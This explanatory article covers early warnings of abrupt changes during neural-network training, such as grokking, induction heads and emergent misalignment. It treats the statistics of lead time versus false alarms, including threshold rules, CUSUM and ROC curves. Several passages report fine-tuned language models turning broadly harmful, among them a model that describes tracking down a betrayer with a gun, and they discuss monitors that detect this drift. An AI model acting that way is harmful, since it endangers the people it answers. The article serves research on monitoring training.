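# False-alarm rate and lead time in early warnings of abrupt change in learning systems

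## Abrupt changes in training and what a warning system does

A neural network can start to generalise, gain a skill or begin to give harmful answers within a small part of its training. An early-warning system tracks some measurement of the network as it trains and raises an alarm when the measurement suggests that such an abrupt change is about to happen. The alarm's usefulness depends on its lead time, which is how long before the change it goes off, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it goes off in training runs where no abrupt change follows. Improving one usually worsens the other.

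A network learns by adjusting its numerical weights in many small updates called steps. A run is the training of one model from start to finish, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and training reduces it on the training examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights, so runs that differ only in their seed have the same settings. Weight decay is a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

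### Three abrupt changes

Grokking is sudden generalisation to test data long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half of all possible problems and tested on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly changed until step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

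That run is an extreme case, because the researchers turned off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, trained a similar transformer on modular addition with weight decay at 1, and it reached 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average. On one of the harder formulas that Power and colleagues tried, their network memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the data.

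Before the model generalizes, someone following a grokking run from outside sees a solved training set and test accuracy stuck near chance. The training loss is already close to zero, so it provides little further information. The test loss is misleading because in the division run it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, and for most of the wait the run appeared to be failing.

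Induction heads are an example of abrupt change in language models. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier in a text to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that helps continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which was the measure of this ability, grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit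 of loss) and then stayed there.

The average loss does show a small bump here, but the bump falls inside the window, so it marks when the change happened and gives no advance warning. Olsson and colleagues note that even a small visible bump is unusual, because the loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens and a new ability such as arithmetic would be "microscopic" on it. Worse predictions on some tokens also partly offset better predictions on others. The new heads made the models better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text full of Dursleys. The researchers had only 15 snapshots of the large models during training, which limits what they can conclude about how sharp the change was in those models.

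Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears in a finished model after further training on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) teaches it a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect, then tested twelve open models checkpoint by checkpoint, comparing each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the two versions behaved about equally well until step 8 of 40, by which point the insecure version had learnt 93% of the coding task. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply.

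In such a run, an operator sees the model improve at its training task. The harm shows only when someone gives it unrelated prompts. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, the secure-code model wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code model described tracking the person down with a gun.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, although in some runs the loss dropped fast and then levelled off. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) are therefore putting it a little too strongly when they call the loss "largely blind" to this kind of change in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. But the loss also falls in healthy fine-tuning runs, so a falling loss doesn't distinguish a dangerous run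 from a harmless one.

It is also unclear how abrupt and how general emergent misalignment is. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve open models showed it with both seeds tried. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by alternating harmful and harmless financial advice as training data. They saw the direction of the weight updates turn suddenly near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not recur in later phases, and such internal signatures did not consistently track behaviour. The model also appeared to recover quickly when trained on harmless advice, but most of this effect disappeared once the harmless answers were about as short as the harmful ones. "Abrupt" therefore fairly describes some runs but not the phenomenon as a whole. When a change has no sharp date, any lead time before it is also less exact.

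### An idea from ecology and climate science

Researchers in other sciences had already encountered systems that look much the same until shortly before they shift. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, trace concern about sudden change in ecosystems to the 1960s. At that time, researchers could predict a shift only if they had the right model of the system, which required having already seen it shift once.

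Generic warning signals promised a way round this. Near a tipping point many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect that theorists call critical slowing down. The 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, derives three signs from it: slower recovery, higher autocorrelation (each measurement resembles the previous one more closely) and higher variance. The argument is short. Let y be the system's distance from its resting state. Between two measurements the system keeps a fraction a of that distance and receives a random shock:

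y(n+1) = a · y(n) + σ · ε(n)

Here ε is a standard normal random number and σ sets the size of the shocks. The variance of y is σ² / (1 − a²). As recovery slows, a moves towards 1 and the variance rises. It is 1.3σ² at a = 0.5, 5.3σ² at 0.9, and about 50σ² at 0.99, even though the shocks stay the same size.

The early evidence was encouraging but a bit thin. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight ancient climate shifts and found rising autocorrelation before every one. Their check against randomised data suggested that about half of these trends could have arisen by chance, though all eight together were very unlikely to. Every record ended in a shift, so the study had no stable climate record in which to count false alarms. The lake experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) was better suited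 to counting them because it included a reference lake. Ecologists added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

Boettiger and colleagues later collected the exceptions, in which some model populations collapse after their variance has fallen (a missed warning) and some systems slow down without an abrupt shift (a false alarm). Scheffer and colleagues had already named both kinds of error and asked whether a signal comes early enough to act on. Some researchers have applied critical slowing down directly to neural networks. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Hennick and Corlouer that derives a warning of this type for training. Other monitors compute quite different scores but are subject to the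 same errors.

### The parts of a warning system

A monitor computes a score at each check, and a higher score is more alarming. The threshold is the value that the score must reach. An alarm rule determines which crossings trigger an alarm. For instance, a sustained rule requires the score to stay above the threshold for several consecutive checks, so a single spike does not trigger one. A separate event criterion defines what the change is and when it happened, so that people can judge the alarms afterwards. The response is whatever the operator does when the alarm goes off. Two monitors from 2026 serve as examples below.

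| Part | Grokking monitor of Wang and colleagues | Misalignment monitor of Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How badly a simple linear model fits the recent course of the network's confidence on 100 fixed examples | Predicted share of misaligned answers, based on how far internal activations have drifted along seven directions such as honesty and power-seeking |
| Threshold | 10 times the run's own baseline | 6% |
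| Alarm rule | Two windows in a row above the threshold | One checkpoint above the threshold |
| Event criterion | First step with 99% test accuracy | More than 6% misaligned answers in an actual evaluation |
| Response | Closer inspection of that stretch of training | A full behavioural evaluation |

Both monitors come from preprints, and the models are small by current standards. One preprint used a two-layer transformer, and the other used mostly models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

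### Two imagined runs

Suppose an operator trains a small network on modular addition and checks a score every 100 steps. The system issues a warning when the score is above 10 on two checks in a row. The numbers in this example are invented, but the time of the event is close to the average that Wang and colleagues measured.

By step 600 the network answers every training problem correctly and almost no test problems. The warning score varies between 1 and 3. At step 1,700 it jumps to 11 but immediately drops back, which does not trigger the alarm. It reaches 12 at step 2,300 and 14 at step 2,400, when the alarm goes off. Test accuracy is still very low. The operator saves a checkpoint and starts testing the network more often. Several hundred steps later test accuracy begins to climb, and the event occurs at step 3,400, when it passes 99%. The lead time is the step of the event minus the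 step of the first alarm, so 3,400 − 2,400 = 1,000 steps. If the alarm had come at step 3,600, the lead time would have been −200 steps.

The operator then trains a second network with weight decay switched off. It also fits the training problems early. Its score passes 10 at steps 2,900 and 3,000, the alarm goes off, and the operator responds as before, but training ends at step 6,000 with test accuracy where it was at the start. This is a negative run, one in which the event never happens, so the alarm is false. When the alarm goes off, the operator cannot tell this run from the first.

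Measuring a detection rate or a false-alarm rate requires more than two runs. If ten runs contain the event and the alarm comes before it in eight of them, the detection rate is 80%. If three of ten runs without the event raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 30%. Some studies count checkpoints or hours instead of runs, and people disagree about which alarms should count as false. A threshold rule's operating point is its detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time.

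Papers often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two runs with the event have peak scores of 14 and 9, and two negative runs have 12 and 4, the run with the event scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation uses no threshold, and with peak scores it also ignores timing, so a monitor whose score peaks only after the event could have an AUROC of 1 and never give a useful warning.

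### What people do with a warning

The easiest response to an alarm is to save a checkpoint, which keeps a copy of the model from before the change to study or return to. A more demanding response is to run evaluations that take too many resources to run at every checkpoint. The most drastic is to stop the run.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's seven runs of open models that became misaligned, the model had learnt 93% of its task on average by the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment, so stopping there would have kept most of the benefit of training. But they found those checkpoints in hindsight, by scoring 720 answers from each one. A fixed stopping point would not have worked either, because the last safe checkpoint in Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with another. An operator who used the first run's stopping point for the second would have stopped far too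 late. A monitor that takes little compute is meant to show operators when to stop during training, provided that its alarms come early enough and people can trust them.

Lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings, because a rising score reaches it sooner, but also more false alarms, because ordinary fluctuations in runs with no abrupt change can reach it too. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but warnings may come late or not at all.

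## How the threshold sets both quantities

Take one finished run and list its scores check by check. With a threshold of h, the first alarm comes at the first check where the score is at least h. Call that check T(h):

T(h) = the smallest n for which S(n) ≥ h

S(n) is the score at check n, and T(c) is the first check at which the score is at least c. Any score that is at least 3 is also at least 2, so T(3) comes no earlier than T(2). If the score reaches 2 but never 3, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes the alarm. The same reasoning works for any two thresholds.

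Raising the threshold either shortens a run's lead time or leaves it unchanged. The false-alarm rate also falls or stays the same, because a negative run triggers an alarm only if its highest score reaches the threshold. Every run with a false alarm at a threshold of 3 therefore also has one at 2. The detection rate can fall too, but it cannot rise, because a later alarm may come after the event.

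This holds for any kind of network, event or noise. It also holds for rules that require several checks in a row at or above the threshold, since three consecutive checks at 3 or above are also three consecutive checks at 2 or above. So if a published table shows false alarms becoming more common as the threshold rises on the same runs, the researchers either changed something else or made a mistake.

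The argument applies to one score at a time. A better score can give both earlier alarms and fewer false ones. The argument also does not establish how much lead time is lost for a given reduction in false alarms. That depends on how the score behaves, and researchers have to measure it by sweeping the threshold over real runs, but a simple model of the noise shows what to expect.

### An example with normal noise

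Suppose the score in a negative run is pure noise, with each of 100 checks drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A single check reaches a threshold of 2 with a probability of about 2.3%. The run avoids a false alarm only if all 100 checks stay below 2, which has a probability of 0.97725¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. About 90% of negative runs therefore raise a false alarm.

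Suppose a run has a precursor that raises the mean score by 0.1 per check, with the same noise, and an event 60 checks after the precursor begins. The mean reaches 2 after 20 checks, which leaves 40 checks before the event.

| Threshold | Negative runs with a false alarm | Checks left when the mean crosses | Median lead with noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 13% | 30 | 41 |
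| 4 | 0.3% | 20 | 31 |

The values in the last column are larger because noise can push the score over the threshold before its mean gets there. With a threshold of 3, an upward fluctuation can do this while the mean is still at 1 or 2. The column includes only checks made after the precursor begins. With a threshold of 2, noise alone sets off an alarm about once every 44 checks, so many of these runs would already have raised a false alarm before the precursor began.

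Each extra unit of threshold shortens the lead by about ten checks, but the reduction in false alarms varies. Going from 2 to 3 cuts them by a factor of seven, and going from 3 to 4 by a factor of 40, because the tail of the normal distribution thins out very quickly. If the score had occasional large spikes, raising the threshold would reduce false alarms much less. A false alarm is also more likely in a longer run. With 1,000 independent checks instead of 100, a threshold of 3 would give false alarms in 74% of negative runs.

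### How the median lead can rise with the threshold

Raising the threshold never lengthens a run's lead, but the median lead that researchers report can still grow if they include only successful alarms. For example, at a low threshold, run A might have a lead of 1,000 steps and run B a lead of 100, so the median is 550. At a higher threshold, run A's lead might shrink to 900 and the monitor might miss run B's event. The median is then 900, because run A's alarm is the only successful one left.

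Run A's warning came later, run B's disappeared, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 50%. The median lead rose only because run B, which had the shorter lead, dropped out of the calculation. Counting the missed run as a lead of zero would have lowered the median from 550 to 450. A median lead over successful alarms is therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate at the same threshold, and a comparison between two thresholds is fair only if it uses the same runs for both.

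### The CUSUM rule

The rule in the normal-noise example uses one check at a time. Factories have used such charts since Walter Shewhart's work on quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. They are simple to run but slow to detect small changes, because they discard all earlier measurements. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change is invisible in the plot, and even a rule that accumulates evidence takes about 500 more observations to detect it.

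Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that asks how soon a rule can notice a change if false alarms must stay rare. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It assumes that the scores follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. At each check, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes how much more likely the new score is under the "after" distribution than under the "before" distribution, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The result is positive if the score favours a change and negative if it does not.
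2. It adds the result to a running total, which starts at zero.
3. If the total is now below zero, it sets the total back to zero.
4. If the total has reached a threshold b, it raises the alarm.

Suppose the noise is standard normal and the change raises the mean by 0.5. The evidence from a score x is then 0.5x − 0.125. Scores of 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 1.1 contribute −0.025, 0.625, −0.325 and 0.425, so the running total, which can't go below 0, is 0, 0.625, 0.3 and then 0.725. No single score is unusual, but if the change has happened, the total will tend to keep climbing.

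Before the change, the evidence averages −0.125 per check, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it averages +0.125. This second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, I, between the two distributions, and it measures how much information each check provides about the change. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, I is half the square of the shift in the mean. After the change, the total takes about b/I checks to reach b.

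The threshold also controls the false alarms. For the total to reach b when nothing has changed, a stretch of scores must look eᵇ times more likely under the wrong distribution than under the right one. From any given starting check, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/eᵇ. The mean time to a false alarm is then at least eᵇ checks, a guarantee that Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) derive in *Beyond boundaries* and that *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) uses to set alarm thresholds for financial data. An operator who wants at least γ checks between false alarms, on average, can therefore set b = ln(γ), which gives

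delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that any rule based on the scores so far that averages at least γ checks between false alarms must have a worst-case average delay of at least about ln(γ)/I when γ is large. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM makes this delay as short as possible for every γ.

### From delay to lead time

These results concern the delay after a change, whereas a warning system has to give its alarm before an event. The precursor connects the two. The change that the monitor detects is the start of the precursor, and the event follows after a gap of G checks. Subtracting the delay from the gap gives the lead time:

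lead ≈ G − ln(γ) / I

For a shift of half a standard deviation, I is 0.125 and ln(10)/0.125 is about 18, so each tenfold cut in false alarms shortens the lead by about 18 checks. With a gap of 100 checks, the formula gives a lead of 63 checks at one false alarm per 100 checks, 45 at one per 1,000, 26 at one per 10,000 and 8 at one per 100,000. At one per million, the alarm comes about 11 checks after the event.

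The differences between these figures are more reliable than the figures themselves, because the formula includes only the part of the delay that grows with γ and omits a constant. For this shift, a standard approximation that treats the running total as Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) gives delays about 20 to 25 checks shorter, so all the leads above are understated by about that much. The lead time lost by cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold hardly changes.

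Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations show the same trade-off. They used a shift of one standard deviation and the Shiryaev rule, a relative of CUSUM that also takes account of how likely a change is at each moment. Making false alarms more than 20,000 times rarer, from a probability of 12% to about 6 in a million, raised the average delay by 21 observations, from 7 to 28.

The more informative the score, the less delay a tenfold cut in false alarms adds. Doubling the shift from half a standard deviation to a whole one makes I four times larger, so the added delay is fewer than 5 checks instead of 18. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to the moment when a language model starts making things up. Using 33 measurements per token, it estimates the information at about 3.5 nats per token, on the simplifying assumption that the measurements are normally distributed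 and independent. At that rate, a tenfold cut would add a delay of about two-thirds of a token.

If a precursor starts 50 checks earlier and is equally clear, the gap G grows by 50 checks, and so does the lead time at every false-alarm rate. If ln(γ)/I is much larger than G, no threshold helps, because one low enough to give a useful warning would break the limit on false alarms. Boettiger and colleagues describe an extreme case, a simulated food chain whose top predator suddenly dies out although neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes beforehand. A monitor of either quantity would get no information (I = 0), so any alarm it gave before the collapse would be due to chance.

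A mean time of γ checks between false alarms can also be converted into the share of negative runs with at least one false alarm. When false alarms are rare, that share is about 1 − e^(−n/γ) for runs of n checks. With 100 checks per run and γ = 1,000, it is just under 10%.

### What training data do to the formula

Lorden's result assumes that the checks are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are both known, and that the score switches from one to the other at a single moment. Scores from training runs are likely to break all three assumptions. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and so tend to have similar scores, and scores computed over overlapping windows of steps also share data. The score of a healthy run can drift as the loss falls, so there may be no fixed distribution before the change. The distribution after the change has to come from earlier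 runs that contained the event, which may have had different settings. A precursor may also build up gradually.

Statisticians have relaxed some of these assumptions. If the distribution after the change is unknown but belongs to a known family, the monitor can estimate it from the scores as they come in. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that such rules have the same delay as CUSUM to a first approximation when false alarms are very rare, although they generally need more memory and computation. They also describe how Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent observations, with I as the long-run rate at which evidence accumulates. But using Lai's version of CUSUM still requires knowing how each score depends on the earlier ones, before and after the change, which nobody is likely to know for a new model or training recipe.

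Correlation between checks can greatly increase the lead time lost when the threshold is raised to reduce false alarms. If each score is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, with the overall spread still at one standard deviation, the same half-standard-deviation shift in the mean gives 19 times less information per check, about 0.0066 instead of 0.125. A tenfold cut in false alarms then shortens the lead by about 350 checks instead of 18. Checking more often also brings diminishing returns, because ten checks in quick succession mostly repeat one another and give much less than ten times the information of one.

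The effect of correlation on false alarms depends on the rule. If the spread of the scores stays the same, a plain threshold gives somewhat fewer false alarms than with independent noise, because 100 correlated checks contain fewer separate chances to cross it. A CUSUM designed for independent checks gives many more, because it counts a run of high scores as repeated evidence when the run may be a single lasting fluctuation. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of a long sum is about 19 times what it would be for independent checks, so the guarantee of eᵇ checks between false alarms no longer holds.

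In practice the spread may also change. If the random shocks keep their size while the correlation between checks rises from 0 to 0.9, the standard deviation of the score grows by a factor of 2.3. A threshold that was three standard deviations above the mean is then only 1.3 standard deviations above it, and the chance that the score crosses it at a single check rises from about 0.1% to nearly 10%.

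Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, describe a related problem with the standard warning signals from ecology and climate science. In red noise, each disturbance resembles the one before. If this correlation rises over time, the system's variance and autocorrelation both increase, as they would near a tipping point, even though the system still recovers from disturbances just as quickly. If the correlation falls, it can hide a real loss of stability. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also some real ones, because the score rises in the same way in both cases. Morr and Boers instead changed the score, estimating the recovery rate separately from the properties of the noise.

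### What a sustained rule costs

A sustained rule is the usual way to keep isolated spikes from triggering an alarm. If the alarm in the normal-noise example requires two checks in a row at 2 or above, the share of negative runs with a false alarm drops from 90% to about 5%, because the probability that two given neighbouring checks both reach 2 is about 0.023², or 1 in 2,000.

On a score that climbs smoothly, this rule delays the alarm by exactly one check, and a rule that needs m checks in a row delays it by m − 1. If checks are 100 steps apart, each additional check in the rule shortens the lead by at least 100 steps. The loss is larger when the score is noisy. In the example with the rising mean, the median lead falls from 50 checks to 41, because most of the very early crossings were single upward fluctuations that happened to come after the precursor began, and these no longer trigger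 an alarm.

Even so, the sustained rule is the better choice in this example. A single crossing of 3 also gives a median lead of 41 checks, but it causes false alarms in 13% of negative runs, compared with 5% for the sustained rule. Two moderately high scores in a row are stronger evidence of a rising mean than one very high score.

That advantage relies on independent noise. If the correlation between neighbouring checks is 0.9, a score above 2 has a nearly 60% chance of still being above 2 at the next check even with no precursor, compared with 2.3% for independent noise. The second check then rules out few false alarms, and the operator would need to space the checks further apart or require more of them, either of which shortens the lead time. A rule that needs five high scores in a row will also usually give its alarm too late if a precursor raises the score only three checks before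 the event.

### ROC curves and the limits of short series

Researchers compare all thresholds at once with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is so high that no run raises an alarm. As the threshold falls, both rates rise or stay the same, so the curve runs from the bottom left of the graph to the top right. A score that carries no information gives the diagonal, and a perfect one gives a curve through the top-left corner. The area under the curve is called the AUROC.

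Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, drew such curves for measles outbreaks in 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. Their score estimated how fast infections were moving away from their usual low level. An alarm counted as correct if a sizeable outbreak followed within the prediction window, 2.5 months in one test and 5 in another. Both curves were better than chance but "far from ideal". The amount of past data in each estimate created a separate trade-off. Estimates from few data points were noisy and gave false alarms, while those from many still reflected the quiet period and produced few correct predictions.

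Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated these error rates for ecological warning signals in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. A field researcher usually has a single time series and no negative runs in which to count false alarms, so they simulated the missing runs. They fitted two models to each series, one of a stable system and one of a system gradually approaching a tipping point, and generated 500 new series from each model. An alarm counts as false if it occurs in a series from the stable model and as a detection if it occurs in a series from the other.

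They did this for three series: a simulated population pushed towards collapse (40 observations), a laboratory population of *Daphnia*, or water fleas (16 observations), and an Antarctic ice-core record of the onset of a glaciation (121 observations), which Dakos and colleagues had analysed earlier. On each series they compared two scores. The usual score measures how consistently the variance in a moving window rises. The other, a likelihood ratio, measures how much better the tipping-point model fits the series than the stable model does.

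| Series | Observations | Detection rate at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection rate at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: variance | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

In the two real series, variance detected about 5% of approaching collapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same as a random alarm would. Detecting 90% of them would mean false alarms in 81% or 93% of stable systems, depending on the series. No threshold fixes this, because the scores of stable and unstable systems overlap almost completely.

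The likelihood ratio did much better on the real series, but it still missed about two-thirds of the *Daphnia* collapses at 5% false alarms. Longer records helped it, and with 121 observations it made no errors in the simulations. In the simulated population, which score was better depended on the operating point. The likelihood ratio had a much higher detection rate at 5% false alarms, but variance had slightly fewer false alarms at 90% detection.

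Boettiger and Hastings call their set-up a "best-case scenario" because it assumes that the system is approaching the kind of tipping point for which these signals exist. The perfect score for the glaciation therefore means that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart in a record of that length, but it does not rule out a third explanation for the record.

They also explain why the usual significance tests do not protect against false alarms. Researchers often measure the rise in a warning signal with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. The standard test for τ assumes independent values. But the signal is usually calculated over overlapping windows, so neighboring values share most of their data and long rises and falls appear by chance. With enough data points, the trend will be statistically significant whether or not a warning signal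 exists. In one of their simulations of a stable system, the autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7. Comparing the result with shuffled observations does not help, because shuffling destroys the natural correlation that produced the chance trend.

A ROC curve does not show lead time, so it matters how much of the series was used to compute it. Morr and Boers tested this with 5,000 random settings. For each setting, they simulated one system that lost stability and one that did not, with changing noise in both. They first gave each indicator the whole series up to the tipping point, then only the first 60%. Every indicator did worse on the shortened series, though the new ones Morr and Boers proposed were still the best. Variance and autocorrelation hardly improved with longer series containing more data points. Their performance depended on how close the observations came to the tipping point,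 because most of the loss of stability happens near the end.

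## What counts as a false alarm and as lead time

Researchers have to decide which runs are negative to calculate a false-alarm rate, and when the event happened to calculate a lead time. They know both in advance in a simulation, but in real training runs they have to choose, and their choice can determine whether the same alarm counts as an error or a success.

### Runs without the event

A run without the event may have been stopped too soon. Wang and colleagues trained their grokking runs for at most 6,000 steps. With that limit, Power and colleagues' division run would have counted as negative and any alarm on it as false, although the network generalised much later. Similarly, if Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped their DeepSeek run at step 8 of 40, they would have recorded it as safe.

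Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, separates runs that stopped too soon from two other kinds of negative run.

| Kind of negative run | Example | What an alarm on it means |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too soon | A grokking run that ends before test accuracy rises | Possibly a correct warning |
| Stuck in a wrong solution | A network whose internal structure looks complete but which never generalises | The score responds to progress that leads nowhere |
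| Built so that the event cannot happen | A language model with one layer, which cannot form induction heads | Certainly a false alarm |

If the event would have come with more training, whether an alarm counts as false depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who always planned to stop at step 6,000 has no use for a warning about an event at step 20,000. But a researcher testing whether the score responds to a real precursor shouldn't count that warning as an error. Suppose four of ten negative runs raise an alarm, and three of those four would have had the event later. The false-alarm rate is 40% with all ten runs, but 1 in 7, or 14%, without those three. Training the negative runs for longer would show which ones have the event later. This should include the runs without alarms, because extending only the runs with alarms could lower the false-alarm rate but would never reveal a missed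 event.

Stuck runs are a harder test for a monitor. In one of Howe's collections of grokking runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because the stuck runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their event. Measuring the false-alarm rate only on runs with little internal change would not have revealed this problem.

Deliberately blocking the event in a run leaves no doubt about whether it would have happened later, but the block may also remove the precursor, which makes false alarms easy to avoid. Howe also requires at least five negative runs in both the tuning set and the test set of any split. Five is still few, because one false alarm in five runs is a rate of 20%.

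Wang and colleagues excluded their runs with weight decay at 2 from both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. These networks reached 99% test accuracy by step 1,528 on average, too soon to count as delayed generalisation. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of grokking, but an operator would still receive any alarms from such runs.

An alarm can also respond to a real change of the wrong kind. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, gives the example of a brain monitor that cannot distinguish the approach of an epileptic seizure from falling asleep. He separates such detections from those that match no transition. This distinction matters for fixing the monitor, because requiring the signal to persist over several checks removes alarms caused by brief spikes but not those caused by sleep, which lasts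 for many checks.

### Alarms that come too early

If a run has its event at step 3,400 and the alarm goes off at step 100, before the network has fitted its training data, the definitions used so far count this as a detection with a lead of 3,300 steps. Noise can produce many such detections. In the earlier example with normal noise and a threshold of 2, suppose the precursor begins after 100 checks and the event follows 60 checks later. About 90% of runs would raise an alarm before the precursor began, and each would be counted as having a lead of more than 60 checks, although the score contained no information yet.

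Researchers who predict epileptic seizures count an alarm as correct only if a seizure starts within a set window. *Data Augmentation for Seizure Prediction with Generative Diffusion Model* (2023) uses two periods that Maiwald and colleagues defined. The seizure prediction horizon is the time that must pass after an alarm before the seizure starts, and the seizure occurrence period is the window that follows, in which the seizure has to start. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (2020) set them at 10 and 30 minutes, so an alarm at noon is correct only if a seizure starts between 12:10 and 12:40. If it starts at 12:05, the patient had too little time to prepare, and if it starts at 3 pm, the alarm was false.

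The same rule would work for training runs, with steps in place of minutes. An alarm might count only if the event comes 200 to 1,500 steps later. Researchers would have to fix the window before seeing the results, since they could otherwise stretch it to fit the alarms.

A window also makes it possible to calculate how well a random alarm would do. If false alarms occur at an average rate of r per hour and the window lasts w hours, the chance of at least one random alarm in a period of that length is

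P ≈ 1 − e^(−r·w)

With a 30-minute window, P is about 10% at one false alarm every five hours and 63% at two an hour. A random predictor would "predict" that share of seizures. Lehnertz recommends this kind of comparison but warns that it may need adjusting when events come at nearly regular times. Training runs with the same settings are such a case. Wang and colleagues' runs with weight decay at 1 reached 99% accuracy at step 3,398, give or take 361 steps. A timer that always went off at step 2,400 would give a lead of around 1,000 steps in most of those runs without using any measurement of the network. It would also go off in every negative run that lasted that long.

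Howe checks whether runs with earlier alarms also have earlier events, a test that a timer would fail. But a rule that detects the event only as it happens would rank the runs perfectly without giving any warning, so Howe reports the ranking together with the lead time.

*CG-MambaNet* (2026), another seizure study, uses a looser rule: an alarm counts as true if it overlaps the pre-seizure period at all, and lead time is measured from when the alarm was triggered. Taken alone, that rule would count an alarm that started hours too early and never switched off as true, and would give it a long lead time.

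### Runs, checkpoints and hours

The false-alarm rate per checkpoint is the share of safe checkpoints that the monitor flags. It is nearly always lower than the rate per run. If a run has n checks, each with an independent chance p of a false alarm, as in the normal-noise example, the rate per run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False alarms per checkpoint | Per run of 13 checks | Per run of 100 checks | Per run of 1,000 checks |
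|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 10% | 63% |

Neighbouring checks are rarely independent, so the actual false-alarm rate per run can be quite different from one calculated by assuming independence. If all the flagged checkpoints belonged to a few runs flagged from start to finish, a rate of 2% per checkpoint would also be 2% per run. If no run had more than one flagged checkpoint, 13 checks per run would give a rate of 26% per run. A checkpoint rate reported alone is therefore consistent with a wide range of rates per run, and the range widens as runs get longer.

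Seizure researchers usually count false alarms per hour because patients wear the device all day. *CG-MambaNet* notes that earlier studies, including its authors' own, counted false predictions in separate 10-second windows. By that method, a ten-minute false alarm counts as 60 false predictions, even though it interrupts the patient only once. The study therefore also counts alarm events, after smoothing the risk score over 60 seconds.

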